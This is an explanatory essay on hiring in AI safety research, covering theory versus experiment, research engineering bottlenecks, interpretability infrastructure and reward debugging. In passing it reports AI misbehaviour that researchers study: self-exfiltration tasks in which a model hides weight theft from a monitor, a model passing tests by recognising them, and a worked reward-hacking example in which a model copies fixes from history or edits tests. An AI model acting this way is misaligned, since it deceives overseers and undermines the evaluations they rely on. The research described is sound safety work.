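Large language models let researchers produce and measure failures that theorists had only been able to argue about. A researcher can describe a situation in which a model would gain by lying, record what it does, change one detail and run the test again a thousand times. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* gives several examples. The institute tested whether AI agents would carry out harmful tasks and found that leading models were surprisingly willing, even when nobody used a trick to get around their safeguards. It also built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could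 copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing.

The new jobs went to people who could program and run experiments, largely because experimental research needs people to build it. By January 2026 the nonprofit FAR AI was doubling in size each year, Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution, and Anthropic's alignment science team was growing even faster. UK AISI, which opened in November 2023, recruited technical staff from industry and academic laboratories.

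Even organisations with theoretical roots began to need engineers. Timaeus, a research nonprofit, bases much of its work on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn. In January 2026, its *Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles* asked for engineers who could turn theoretical insights into research tools and scale experiments to models with around 100 billion parameters. The engineers did not need to know the theory in depth. That April, the research scientists Timaeus sought included an "experimentalist" who understood enough theory to follow the research.

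### Why experiments create more jobs

By 2024, MATS was warning theorists about the change. In a footnote to their study of hiring needs, yams and colleagues wrote that there were "few opportunities" for theoretical researchers whose work was not "prosaic". They explained that prosaic work, meaning work on AI built with methods like today's, dominated both the jobs and the funding.

This was a judgement about the market and is little evidence of whether the research was worth doing. It also came partly from how MATS set up the study, in which yams and colleagues defined AI safety as research on current and future technological paradigms, with a preference for theory strongly grounded in experiment. That definition made them unlikely to find much demand for other kinds of theory among the people they interviewed.

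Still, their interviews suggest that more people wanted to originate research directions than there were jobs for them. Training programmes received many applications from these aspiring Connectors, but few organisations wanted to hire any. Connectors are not the same as theorists, since most can run experiments, but an inexperienced theorist has a similar problem finding work. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, replied that the ideas would have to be really good, because many such people did not have very good ones.

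The numbers differ mainly because experimental work is easier to divide. Suppose a team has 40 experiments to run, and each would take one engineer a month. One engineer would need more than three years to finish them, while ten would need four months. By then, the team would probably have another 40 to run based on the results. The team needs managers and chips as it grows, but it does not run out of work.

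Theoretical work is much harder to divide among many people than experimental work. Until someone finds the right definition or the right way to state a problem, there may be no work to give a tenth researcher. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, had two research staff, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu. It was trying to grow by 50% to 100%, which is very fast for any organisation, but that meant hiring only one or two people.

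Soares wrote in 2018 that MIRI was excited about its new projects because they were more "scalable in researcher hours". MIRI could turn the work of engineers from many backgrounds into progress. That scalability makes experimental research easy to staff, and MIRI was trying to bring it to theoretical research.

Employers and funders also find theorists harder to judge than experimentalists, who can point to finished experiments and working code. Soares admitted that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly from abstract arguments, with few concrete demonstrations. MIRI made this worse by keeping much of its research private, and Demski later wrote that secrecy had deprived the work of feedback and probably slowed it down. A researcher who left MIRI's staff for Anthropic wrote, in a comment on *Why I'm joining Anthropic*, that MIRI's hiring bar was too high and that it should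 hire more researchers.

### Does hiring follow need?

The case for theory starts from the possibility that we will not learn much about far more capable models from experiments on today's. For example, Kidd said that a sufficiently capable system might realise it is in training and produce whatever its trainers want to see, regardless of its own goals.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and has a test that every safe model passes. If unsafe models pass 20% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 83%. If a more capable unsafe model recognises the test and passes 98% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 50.5%. Repeating the test would help if the model sometimes failed to recognise it, but a model that always recognised it would pass every time.

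Soares made a related argument from evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up wanting things that used to go along with this, and once they were clever enough, they invented birth control. Someone studying early humans might have concluded that their aims matched what evolution had selected for. In the same way, Soares expected that even after major progress in making current systems robust, an AI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

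Theorists also argue that researchers do not yet understand the problem well enough to know what to measure. Soares admitted being unable to explain what "optimization" means without risking nonsense, and thought people would need much more precise concepts to control a very powerful system. In its January 2024 strategy, MIRI said the field was mostly working on topics other than the core difficulties, or assuming those difficulties away.

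On this view, the shortage of jobs for theorists reflects the preferences of existing organisations and their funders. The funders MATS interviewed, for example, preferred established research directions. An approach that no organisation pursues also has no vacancies. When MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team, the number of jobs in that research fell, although there was no new evidence about whether the research was needed.

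MIRI is unusually pessimistic, but UK AISI shares part of this worry. Its alignment team notes that many approaches rely on experiments that "may or may not generalise". The team looks for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that if a process such as training has converged (settled down), some claim about the system must be true. Researchers then need separate evidence, often from experiments, that the training will converge.

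One method the team studies is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge and the honest side is supposed to win. Theoretical work has shown that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument whose flaw would take an honest debater exponentially longer to find. If the dishonest side needs *n*² steps and the honest side 2ⁿ, then at *n* = 50 the first needs 2,500 steps and the second about a million billion. Models too weak to construct such arguments would make debate look safe in an experiment. Nobody can tell from the theory alone whether real models will argue this way, and UK AISI lists that as a question for experiments.

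MIRI's history is the best evidence against attributing the shift to fashion and funding. Its leaders believed in theoretical research more than almost anyone, had years of funding, and had little need to please academic reviewers. They still gave up on their main research programme and later on the theory team. Even a field run entirely by people who shared their preference for theory might have ended up with few jobs for theorists.

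MIRI decided that alignment research of every kind, including experimental work, was moving too slowly, so it wants governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. The programme it called a failure in 2020 was its engineering-heavy one. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI safety discuss agency.

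Much of the disagreement is therefore about time. If extremely capable AI is a few years away, a research programme that needs decades looks like a poor use of talented people. Kidd thought AI systems might do those decades of work much faster, and that people should develop slow research agendas now so that they can hand them over to those systems. This argument supports funding some theorists, though probably not as many people as experimental teams want to hire. The case for theory is that a few people might matter a great deal, whereas vacancies mostly reflect how many people existing teams can put to work.

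### Who pays for theorists now

The largest new source of money is the Alignment Project, a UK AISI grant programme that started in July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million). Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

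By February 2026 total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applicants succeeded. In 2025 AISI awarded between £50,000 and £1 million per grant. The first 60 grants averaged at most £450,000, and probably less, since the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second round.

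The programme funds experiments as well as theory, but it gives theory unusual prominence. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* reproduces the programme's research priorities, arranged from most theoretical to most empirical. The list opens with information theory and cryptography, followed by computational complexity, economic and game theory, and probabilistic methods. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make them easier to predict.

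Bergemann and Morris are already professors. Grants like theirs bring theorists into the field without creating many vacancies, so counting job adverts would miss most of this demand.

ARC is the clearest example of an employer that still recruits for theory. It is trying to explain mathematically how neural networks produce their behaviour, so its theorists study the kind of AI that companies are building. ARC takes visiting researchers year-round, usually for ten weeks each, and most of its staff started that way. It has much higher requirements for hiring someone directly into a permanent post. Most successful applicants have a strong background in a subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Machine learning experience helps but is not required.

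ARC also mentors fellows at MATS. MATS asks applicants to that stream for the mathematical background of a strong undergraduate at a top-20 university and a possible interest in joining ARC full-time by September 2027. These requirements are much less unusual than MIRI's old ones, which suggests that ARC has problems it can explain to a capable newcomer. In an earlier call for applicants, ARC said that its research had reached concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and that it was keen to hire people with that background even if they had never worked on alignment.

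MATS ran a theory track in autumn 2026, two years after warning that theorists had few opportunities. One stream covered Agent Foundations, including when one reasoner should trust another. MATS wanted people who were fluent in formal reasoning, could work independently and wrote clearly about abstract ideas. Strong candidates had come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics, formal philosophy and economic theory. The fellowships lasted only ten weeks, and fellows who wanted to continue would still have to find a job or a grant.

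ARC is also accepting expressions of interest from "automation engineers", who would use AI to automate its research, though it has no timeline for hiring any. ARC gives no reason for its interest, so it is unclear whether AI's recent results in mathematics influenced it.

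## Why are research engineers so often named as the bottleneck?

An experiment on a large model usually needs software that nobody has written yet. Research engineers write it, and until it works, the scientists have no results to interpret. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), one of the best-known studies by Anthropic's interpretability team, searched the inside of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, for the patterns that stand for particular ideas. A member of the team said the paper would have been impossible without research engineers, and the team has published unusually detailed notes on who did what in the study.

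### From idea to result

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A single number rarely means anything a person would recognise. The team hypothesised that meaning lies in patterns across the whole list, which it called features. One feature might represent the Golden Gate Bridge and another an error in computer code, and a model could hold many more features than the list has numbers. The team had already found features in a toy model with a single layer, but it did not know whether the method would work on a model of commercial size.

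The method is to train a second neural network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations from a small number of features. If *x* is the list, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

where *d*ᵢ is the pattern for feature *i*, *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active (zero for nearly all features on any given token), and *b* is a constant. Training tries to make the following as small as possible, on average, over many tokens:

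‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + … + *f*ₙ‖*d*ₙ‖)

The first part measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations. The second part grows when many features are active at once, so it pushes the network to represent each token with few of them. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two.

The mathematics is short, and a good student could probably program a small version in a day or two. Most of the remaining work was engineering.

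The team first had to run Sonnet on a large amount of text and record the activations halfway through the model. Then it had to shuffle the activations, because neighbouring tokens come from the same document and the autoencoder might otherwise train for a while on only a recipe and then only a court judgment. Jonathan Marcus, with help from Tom Conerly, built a shuffle that could handle the volume.

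The researchers next needed code to train the autoencoder. For smaller models, an autoencoder could run on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. According to *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability*, a forum summary of a discussion among the researchers, the challenge with commercial models was spreading the autoencoder across many GPUs. Adly Templeton wrote the code that did this. Other engineers built software to manage large numbers of computing jobs that depended on each other's results.

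Machine-learning code is hard to debug because a mistake often makes the results slightly worse without crashing anything. Conerly pushed the team to train a standard set of autoencoders regularly to catch code changes that made the results worse. The formula itself could also be wrong. If its second part, the penalty, added up only the *f*s and left out the lengths ‖*d*‖, the network could halve every *f* and double every *d*, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making anything sparser. The team had previously prevented this by forcing every pattern to have a length of one. Trenton Bricken proposed multiplying each *f* by its pattern's length instead, and after Conerly and Templeton checked the idea, it became one of the project's bigger improvements.

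The team had to choose settings for the full-sized run before starting it. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, doubling the features means halving the steps. The team trained many smaller autoencoders, found that the best achievable score improved fairly smoothly with more compute, and used that trend to plan the largest run.

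The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In the largest, 65% of the features never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, compared with 35% in the middle one. The largest therefore had about 12 million working features and the middle one about 2.7 million, so an autoencoder eight times as big had only a little over four times as many working features.

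In the last stage, analysis, the team had another model, Claude 3 Opus, judge whether about a thousand pieces of text that activated a feature matched its supposed meaning, and repeated this for a few example features. The team also changed features while Sonnet was running. Sonnet normally refused to write a scam email, but it wrote one when the researchers forced a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum. These tests needed their own software to record activations, put altered ones back, and let researchers try one feature after another without long waits.

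"Scaling Monosemanticity" has 26 authors but lists only two, Templeton and Conerly, as core contributors, and much of the work it credits to them is infrastructure and training code.

### Why size makes it hard

If a model's activations at one layer are 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, a billion tokens take up about 16 terabytes. A disk that reads a gigabyte a second would need about four and a half hours to read them once. Recording every layer of an 80-layer model would take about 1,300 terabytes, or 1.3 petabytes. Anthropic's 2026 advert *Research Engineer, Interpretability* lists collecting and shuffling petabytes of activations as a typical project.

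The autoencoder is also very large. Anthropic keeps Sonnet's dimensions secret, but if we assume 8,192 again, each feature needs 8,192 numbers to detect it and another 8,192 to describe its pattern. An autoencoder with a million features would take up about 34 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. One with 34 million features would take up 1.1 terabytes and need at least 14 of those GPUs, not counting the extra memory that training uses.

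*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, published in February 2026 by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, described collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. One layer's activations for three billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes after compression, or roughly 11,000 bytes per token, so the 16-terabyte example is realistic.

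Running the model in a simple way, at 100 tokens a second, would have taken 347 days. Goodfire's engineers instead modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly, and reached 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-GPU machine. Ten of these machines could finish the job in about six hours.

SGLang is fast partly because it joins text from unrelated documents into one batch and cuts long documents into chunks. This mixes the activations together, so the engineers had to work out which document and token each one belonged to. If they had got this wrong, the autoencoder would probably still have trained normally, and the researchers would have seen convincing features attached to the wrong words. The engineers also had to get the data off the GPUs without slowing the model down, so they first copied it to spare GPU memory, and a separate process then moved it to ordinary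 memory and on to disk.

Goodfire's engineers also saved some work by not supporting an SGLang optimisation that mainly helps when a model generates text. They only needed the model to process existing text.

Engineers could not have removed every obstacle, though. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all of Sonnet's features with their current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. They thought the field needed far more efficient algorithms, and developing those is at least partly a research problem.

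### The 2021 case for engineers

The claim that engineers themselves are in short supply is older than the paper. In late 2021 Andy Jones, who worked at Anthropic and later co-wrote the paper, argued in a forum post that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work. Jones wrote that Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff but was short of engineers specifically, and that several other safety organisations felt the same.

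Jones thought the shortage came from a sudden change in the research. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, many people in AI safety suspected that it might already have some of the problems of more dangerous future systems. They could now run experiments, but these needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code. Few people in AI safety had learned to handle software on that scale, because they had not needed to before. Arrow's model predicts this kind of shortage, in which demand rises faster than people can respond to it.

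Jones said people should apply if they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it, or if they could reach that level with a month or two of practice. This test required no research, whereas Google DeepMind's old rule of thumb was about reproducing a research paper. The task was close to the daily work of Jones and colleagues. Jones also asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer.

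According to Jones, many engineers were applying for research jobs because they imagined that researchers had the interesting ideas and engineers tidied up afterwards. They did badly because employers were judging them on the wrong skills. Jones said the two jobs had largely merged at Anthropic. One of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the system that programs used to communicate, while some of its purest engineers had spent weeks studying how models learned. Jones also said that the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were both engineers.

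The readers who replied were less sure that the field was short of people. Anthropic had just rejected one of them for a research job. Another, a self-taught web developer, had spent four frustrating years trying to get into machine learning or AI safety. This reader pointed out that Redwood Research had recently received 500 applications for 30 places on a machine-learning training course. Redwood had said it was turning away many people who seemed promising and competent. The reader felt that people in the field were describing an emergency that only the top 1% of programmers could help with, and only if they could move to the San Francisco Bay Area.

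Location came up several times. Anthropic required people to work in person, which ruled out an engineer in Ukraine and an experienced engineer who was raising a child and could work only part-time from home. Anthropic chose these conditions, so its pool of good engineers was smaller partly by its own decision. It may have had good reasons, since a new team learns a lot by sitting together. Anthropic has since relaxed the rule a little and will consider exceptional candidates for remote work on the interpretability team.

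One commenter objected to the question about AI and the future, arguing that employers who asked it would select people who speak impressively, including some whom better-organised technology companies had already rejected for weak programming. Jones replied that the question was only a test for readers to apply to themselves.

Another reader asked how an average software engineer with five years' experience could become the kind of engineer Anthropic wanted. Jones had planned a second post on this but found the subject much harder than expected, even though Anthropic could recognise such engineers.

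The post is good evidence of what one employer believed in 2021, but Jones was recruiting at the time and wrote before AI agents could do much programming. A commenter at another company, Cohere, said its safety team had the same difficulty. The post's list of places to apply now includes Apollo Research, which was founded in 2023, so someone evidently thought the advice was worth updating.

### Engineers and managers at Anthropic

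A member of Anthropic's interpretability team commented under the MATS study that by 2024 the team wanted managers even more than engineers. yams replied that many organisations promote managers from within, often after more than a year there. This may only shift the shortage back to engineers, because a team that promotes a good engineer to manager then has to replace them.

The team's priorities later changed. In *Research Manager, Interpretability*, an expression-of-interest listing, Anthropic said the team had no open manager posts but was "actively growing" its research engineers and scientists. It had also split the leadership, as yams had expected it might. The manager handles people, hiring and delivery, and works alongside a research lead who does not manage anyone. Anthropic still wanted managers with a technical background and at least two to five years of management experience.

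Anthropic listed pay of $340,000 to $425,000 for the manager and $315,000 to $560,000 for the interpretability engineer. The top of the engineer's range is much higher, but that may be because the range covers more levels of seniority, so we cannot tell from pay which of the two is scarcer.

The wording of the adverts is even less helpful. The manager listing includes the sentence "Few things can accelerate this work more than great managers." Anthropic used almost the same sentence in an earlier advert for research engineers, with "great infrastructure" in place of "great managers".

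### What employers ask for now

Anthropic's 2026 advert for interpretability engineers contains the clearest recent statement that engineering is holding research back. As the research has matured, the company wrote, "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck." Anthropic now uses interpretability in safety audits of its newest models, so the engineers' tools must be reliable and ready on time. It also advertised for an early member of a new infrastructure group within the interpretability team, to give researchers deep, secure-by-default access to frontier models.

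This tells us what is slowing the research, but it doesn't show that the posts are hard to fill. A team whose work has suddenly grown will be short of engineers for a while, even if every engineer it approaches accepts. Anthropic does not say in the advert how long it has been looking or how many people have turned it down.

Google DeepMind was hiring for similar work in the summer of 2026. The American version of its listing, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), gives the pay, and the London version lists the required experience. DeepMind (2026) also advertised for an engineer to work on safety measures for its most advanced models. Anthropic's alignment team advertised a similar job in London, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026).

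| Post | Advertised salary | Experience wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, interpretability | $315,000–560,000 | 5–10 years or more of building software; no research experience needed |
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–500,000; £250,000–270,000 in London | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering; some part in experimental AI research |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety and alignment | $174,000–253,000 plus equity | 3 years of software or machine learning; work with research teams |
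| Google DeepMind, safety measures | Not given here | 5 years of software; work in a frontier AI environment |

The lowest salary in Anthropic's interpretability range is nearly 25% higher than the highest in Google DeepMind's range. Equity and bonuses could narrow or widen that gap, and the jobs may differ in seniority. Still, an engineer who could get either job has a reason to ask Google DeepMind for more, and any difficulty Google DeepMind has in hiring could come partly from Anthropic's salaries.

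Employers also differ in what they require of research engineers. Someone who has built reliable software for ten years but never worked on a research project could apply to Anthropic's interpretability team but would fall short of Google DeepMind's stated minimum. An engineer with three years' experience in a university research group would meet DeepMind's minimum but not Anthropic's requirements. "Research engineer" therefore covers several kinds of people, and employers can all report a shortage of them while rejecting each other's preferred candidates.

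Jones had similarly noticed that Anthropic advertised for "security engineers", "infrastructure engineers" and "research engineers" because people it liked used those titles for themselves. It mostly wanted excellent general engineers, ideally with deep experience in something the team lacked.

*come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* (2025) advertised another version of the job, on the Safeguards team, which tries to stop people from misusing Anthropic's models. The team wanted people with a strong machine learning background, at several levels of seniority, and did not require safety experience. They would build systems that check every exchange with Claude Opus for dangerous content. This is difficult partly because a request to find a flaw in a program may come from an attacker or from the person trying to fix it. One reader replied that most people who could do this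 job would reduce risk more by working on misaligned AI. If so, filling the vacancy could worsen the shortage on a more valuable team.

### Why good programmers miss the bar

Many professional programmers have never worked on anything like the software inside a frontier AI company. According to yams and colleagues, many developers who started work on one of these huge codebases would "risk drowning". The companies build nearly everything on code they have written themselves, so clumsy code from one new hire slows down everyone who later uses or extends it. A messy script that produces the right graph may be good enough for a small nonprofit, but at Anthropic the same script might have to run across thousands of chips.

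The type of experience matters too. Building websites teaches useful things about reliability and teamwork, but a web developer may never have had to split one calculation across many machines or track down an error that shows up only as a slightly worse training curve. Jones listed experience with distributed systems and numerical computing among the common traits of Anthropic's engineers. Several engineers had one or none of the listed traits, but all of them had been great software engineers before they came to AI safety.

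Some very good engineers might also dislike the pace. Anthropic's interpretability team wants people who find whatever is slowing the research down, fix it and move on, often without a clear specification. Anthropic tells applicants that the team isn't trying to get the last 0.1% of performance. An engineer who has spent years making one stable service slightly more efficient might find this approach careless and might seem slow to the researchers.

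The people who do well often come from work on other large computing systems. Anthropic points out that training a big autoencoder is much like training a language model, and that interpretability researchers need their own version of the software that runs models for customers. It also said that its experience training Claude helped the 2024 project succeed. This overlap helps infrastructure engineers who know nothing about interpretability, but it also means that safety teams want many of the same people as teams building commercial AI, including teams at their own company.

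A conventional career is not essential, though. Jones had never seen Anthropic's staff more excited about a new hire than they were about an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

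## Why is it rare to find infrastructure skill and research judgment in one person?

Some employers want engineers who can also judge which experiments are worth running. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for a "strong generalist" with experience in areas such as model training, research infrastructure or large distributed systems, who also thinks rigorously about "research taste". Engineering skill of this kind and research judgment are each hard to find, and people usually learn them in different places.

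### What the two skills involve

Infrastructure skill includes distributed training: splitting the training of one model across many chips, keeping the chips synchronized, and saving progress often enough that a crash loses an hour of work instead of a week. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a talk for a course at Argonne National Laboratory, allots about half an hour to starting a training run and an hour to keeping it running. Infrastructure engineers also speed up inference, the running of a trained model, as Goodfire's engineers did.

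Another part of the job is building environments for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward for doing well. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model can use, a sealed-off computer to work on and a grader that assigns the reward. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained one model across 147 environments.

Infrastructure engineers also have to find faults. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the company trained a small language model, SmolLM3, on 384 GPUs for nearly a month. Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply. The shared storage was nearly full and kept evicting data that the run still needed, so the team copied the data onto every machine. The slowdowns continued, and the team could reproduce them on any single machine it picked, which ruled out broken hardware. Finally,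 it found that planning a shorter run reduced the slowdowns, because the code that loaded the data was building an index that grew with the number of planned training steps. An engineer could have solved these problems without any opinion about what the model should learn.

Research judgment covers choosing, scoping and interpreting experiments. Suppose a team wonders whether a model lies more when it thinks nobody is checking. Someone has to decide whether the answer is worth a month of work. They then have to find the smallest experiment that could change the team's mind, perhaps two prompts that differ by one sentence, and decide whether a difference in the results means anything. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, mentions a test whose ranking changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. This is unsurprising, since a model that gets half of all such questions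 right will typically score about eight percentage points away from 50% on 36 questions, and about two points away on 500.

### A training run whose reward suddenly jumps

Some problems need both skills at once. Suppose a team is using reinforcement learning to train a model to fix bugs. The model makes 1,000 attempts per round, each earning a reward of 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The average reward has been 0.40 for days, and overnight it rises to 0.54. The model may have become better at fixing bugs, but a software fault, a flawed grader or a cheating model could each produce the same rise.

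The software fault could be a slow disk that makes 300 of the longest attempts run out of time. The training system discards these attempts because the delay is not the model's fault. Long attempts tend to be on hard tasks, so only 20 of the 300 would have succeeded. Of the remaining 700 attempts, 380 succeed, which gives an average of 0.54. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work inside three coding agents and excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of attempts because of timeouts and failed setups.

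The grader could also be flawed. Each task comes with a reference solution, and a badly written grader may apply that solution before running the tests, so every attempt passes. If 240 of the 1,000 attempts are on newly added tasks with this defect, all 240 pass, along with 40% of the other 760, and the average is again 0.54. Du and colleagues found this defect in about 2.5% of the tasks they inspected.

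Or the model could be exploiting the grader. The files it works on may include the program's history, which contains the version where a human fixed the bug. If the model learns to look there and copies the answer in 240 attempts, the average is again 0.54. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues measured rates of 4.6% to 20.5% for reading the history and 2.4% to 19.4% for editing the test files.

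An infrastructure specialist would probably find the slow disk quickly, because the number of discarded attempts would have risen sharply. But with a flawed grader or a cheating model, every machine works normally and the tests pass, so the specialist might report a healthy run. A researcher who didn't know the infrastructure might credit the jump in reward to their latest change to the training method. A careful researcher who tested the model on fresh tasks with a different grader would see that it hadn't improved, but still wouldn't know why the reward had gone up.

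Someone with both skills could sort this out in an afternoon. They would first count how many attempts ended in each way, then submit an empty answer to the grader on some of the newly solved tasks. If the empty answer passed, the grader would be broken. Otherwise, they would read what the model did in its successful attempts. Some of these checks can be done before training starts, when *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing graders with many unusual inputs.

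The cause also affects what the model learns. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If a flawed grader passes all eight attempts in a group, none is above average, so the model learns nothing, which wastes computing time but does little other harm. If two attempts pass by copying the answer and six honest ones fail, the average is 0.25. The copied attempts score 0.75 above it and the honest ones 0.25 below, so training teaches the model to copy. The team should therefore stop the run soon if the model is cheating, unless it is a safety team studying how models learn to cheat, in which case it should save everything.

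Choosing a repair also takes judgment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which usually require changing what earns reward, from loose environments, which require fixing bugs or enforcing unwritten rules. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

Teams do sometimes mistake infrastructure faults for problems with the learning algorithm. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a team that made this mistake when training a coding model crashed and progressed slowly. The team put considerable effort into tuning the algorithm and trying variants. When it later checked a sample of the model's early attempts, about 16% contained at least one failure of the sealed-off computers the model worked on. One bug had corrupted the grader's output on 6% to 7% of samples, in effect turning passes into failures or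 the reverse. After the repairs, training collapses became about ten times rarer. This team could clearly build infrastructure, so having both skills in a team doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for the cause in the right place first.

Hugging Face had better luck. After the slowdowns were over, SmolLM3 trained for two days with no visible problems. But at about one trillion tokens, the team found that it was performing worse than an older model had at the same stage, despite being nearly twice the size and having better data. The team had already tested almost every difference between the two models except the code that split the new one across two GPUs. That code gave both GPUs the same random seed, so the two halves of the model started with related values when they should have been independent. The team found and fixed the bug within a day, then restarted training from the beginning.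 Somebody had to know how good the model should have been by then to notice the problem, and fixing it required an understanding of how the code divided the model.

### The arithmetic of asking for several skills

Suppose an employer wants cluster engineering, research judgment and clear writing, and one candidate in ten has each. If the three skills are independent, one candidate in a thousand (1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10) has all of them. Among 400 applicants, the expected number with all three is 0.4, and there is a 67% chance that nobody has them all.

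Skills are rarely independent, however. If 100 in 1,000 candidates have each skill, at most 100 have all three, if the same people have every skill. If half of the good cluster engineers also have research judgment, and half of those write well, 25 in 1,000 have all three. But if years of work on clusters leave so little time for research that only one good cluster engineer in 50 has research judgment, and one in ten of those writes well, only one candidate in 5,000 has all three.

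The employer can find far more people by asking for slightly less. If one candidate in a thousand meets all three requirements, dropping one requirement raises that to ten in a thousand. Keeping all three but accepting the best fifth of candidates at each skill, instead of the best tenth, raises it to eight in a thousand.

Employers may also get a misleading impression of how the two skills are related, because they see only the people who apply. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 programmers, a tenth have infrastructure skill and a tenth have research judgment, independently of each other. Then 100 have both, 900 have only infrastructure skill and 900 have only research judgment. If only these 1,900 apply, every applicant who lacks one skill has the other. Good engineers will seem to make poor researchers, although the two skills are unrelated in the whole group.

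### How often employers ask for both

The 3,654 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board give a rough idea of how often employers want research and software engineering in the same person. The research tag appears on 43.0% of postings and the software engineering tag on 20.7%. If the two tags were statistically independent, 8.9% of postings (43.0% × 20.7%) would have both. The table makes the same comparison for other groups.

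| Employer | Pair of tags | Postings with both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | Research and software engineering | 362 (9.9%) | 326 (8.9%) |
| AI companies | Research and software engineering | 111 (17.2%) | 94 (14.5%) |
| UK AISI | Research and software engineering | 45 (20.9%) | 39 (18.0%) |
| AI companies | Software engineering and security | 129 (20.0%) | 123 (19.1%) |
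| AI companies | Research and security | 52 (8.1%) | 116 (18.0%) |

Employers ask for research and software engineering together a little more often than chance would predict. The excess at UK AISI is only six postings, which could easily be luck. The research tag also appears on 48% of the software postings, which is a more useful figure for a software engineer looking at the board.

AI companies combine research with security less than half as often as chance would predict. This fits the idea that they run security as a separate department.

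The main weakness of the calculation is that postings average only about 1.6 tags each. If the board allowed only one tag per posting, no pair would ever appear, whatever the jobs required. Having so few tags makes every pair appear less often, so employers probably combine research and software more often than the table suggests. It also explains some of the gap for research and security, but probably not all of it, because software and security appear together slightly more often than expected even with so few tags.

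The tags are also much broader than infrastructure skill and research judgment. A job building a website for researchers could have both tags without involving running a cluster or choosing an experiment.

### Why people learn one half at a time

Universities mainly reward new findings, while companies mainly reward systems that keep working. Doctoral students spend years choosing research questions, finding out that some were bad, and defending their results to skeptics. But their code often has to work only until the paper comes out, and hardly any of them get 384 GPUs for a month. Company engineers learn to maintain code that many people depend on, but a manager or customer often decides what they build.

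Job requirements follow the same division. *The AI Roles Continuum* (Piskala, 2026) compared public job descriptions and found that research scientist posts typically require an advanced degree, usually a PhD, and a strong publication record. Research engineer posts require excellent programming and systems design skills, but typically not a PhD.

Estimates of how long each skill takes to learn are vague. MATS heard in its late-2025 interviews that the engineering skill needed to put safety measures into commercial models usually takes "years of industry experience" to develop, which is consistent with the five to ten or more years of experience that Anthropic's interpretability team wants. A PhD usually takes four to six years, though plenty of people finish one without good research judgment. Acquiring both skills through a PhD and then five years of engineering would take about a decade.

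Research judgment may be slower to learn because each lesson takes longer. If an engineer fixes two faults a week and a researcher finishes a project every three months, then after five years the engineer has seen about 500 faults and the researcher 20 projects. A researcher can learn faster by running smaller experiments, or by guessing the results of other people's experiments before reading them. The guesses are quick to check, but published papers leave out most of the ideas that failed.

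People can also learn some of the infrastructure side cheaply. Verma did every run in the book on one or a few GPUs, and still had runs that collapsed, models that exploited their rewards, and a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It is harder to get experience outside a large company with faults that appear only across hundreds of chips.

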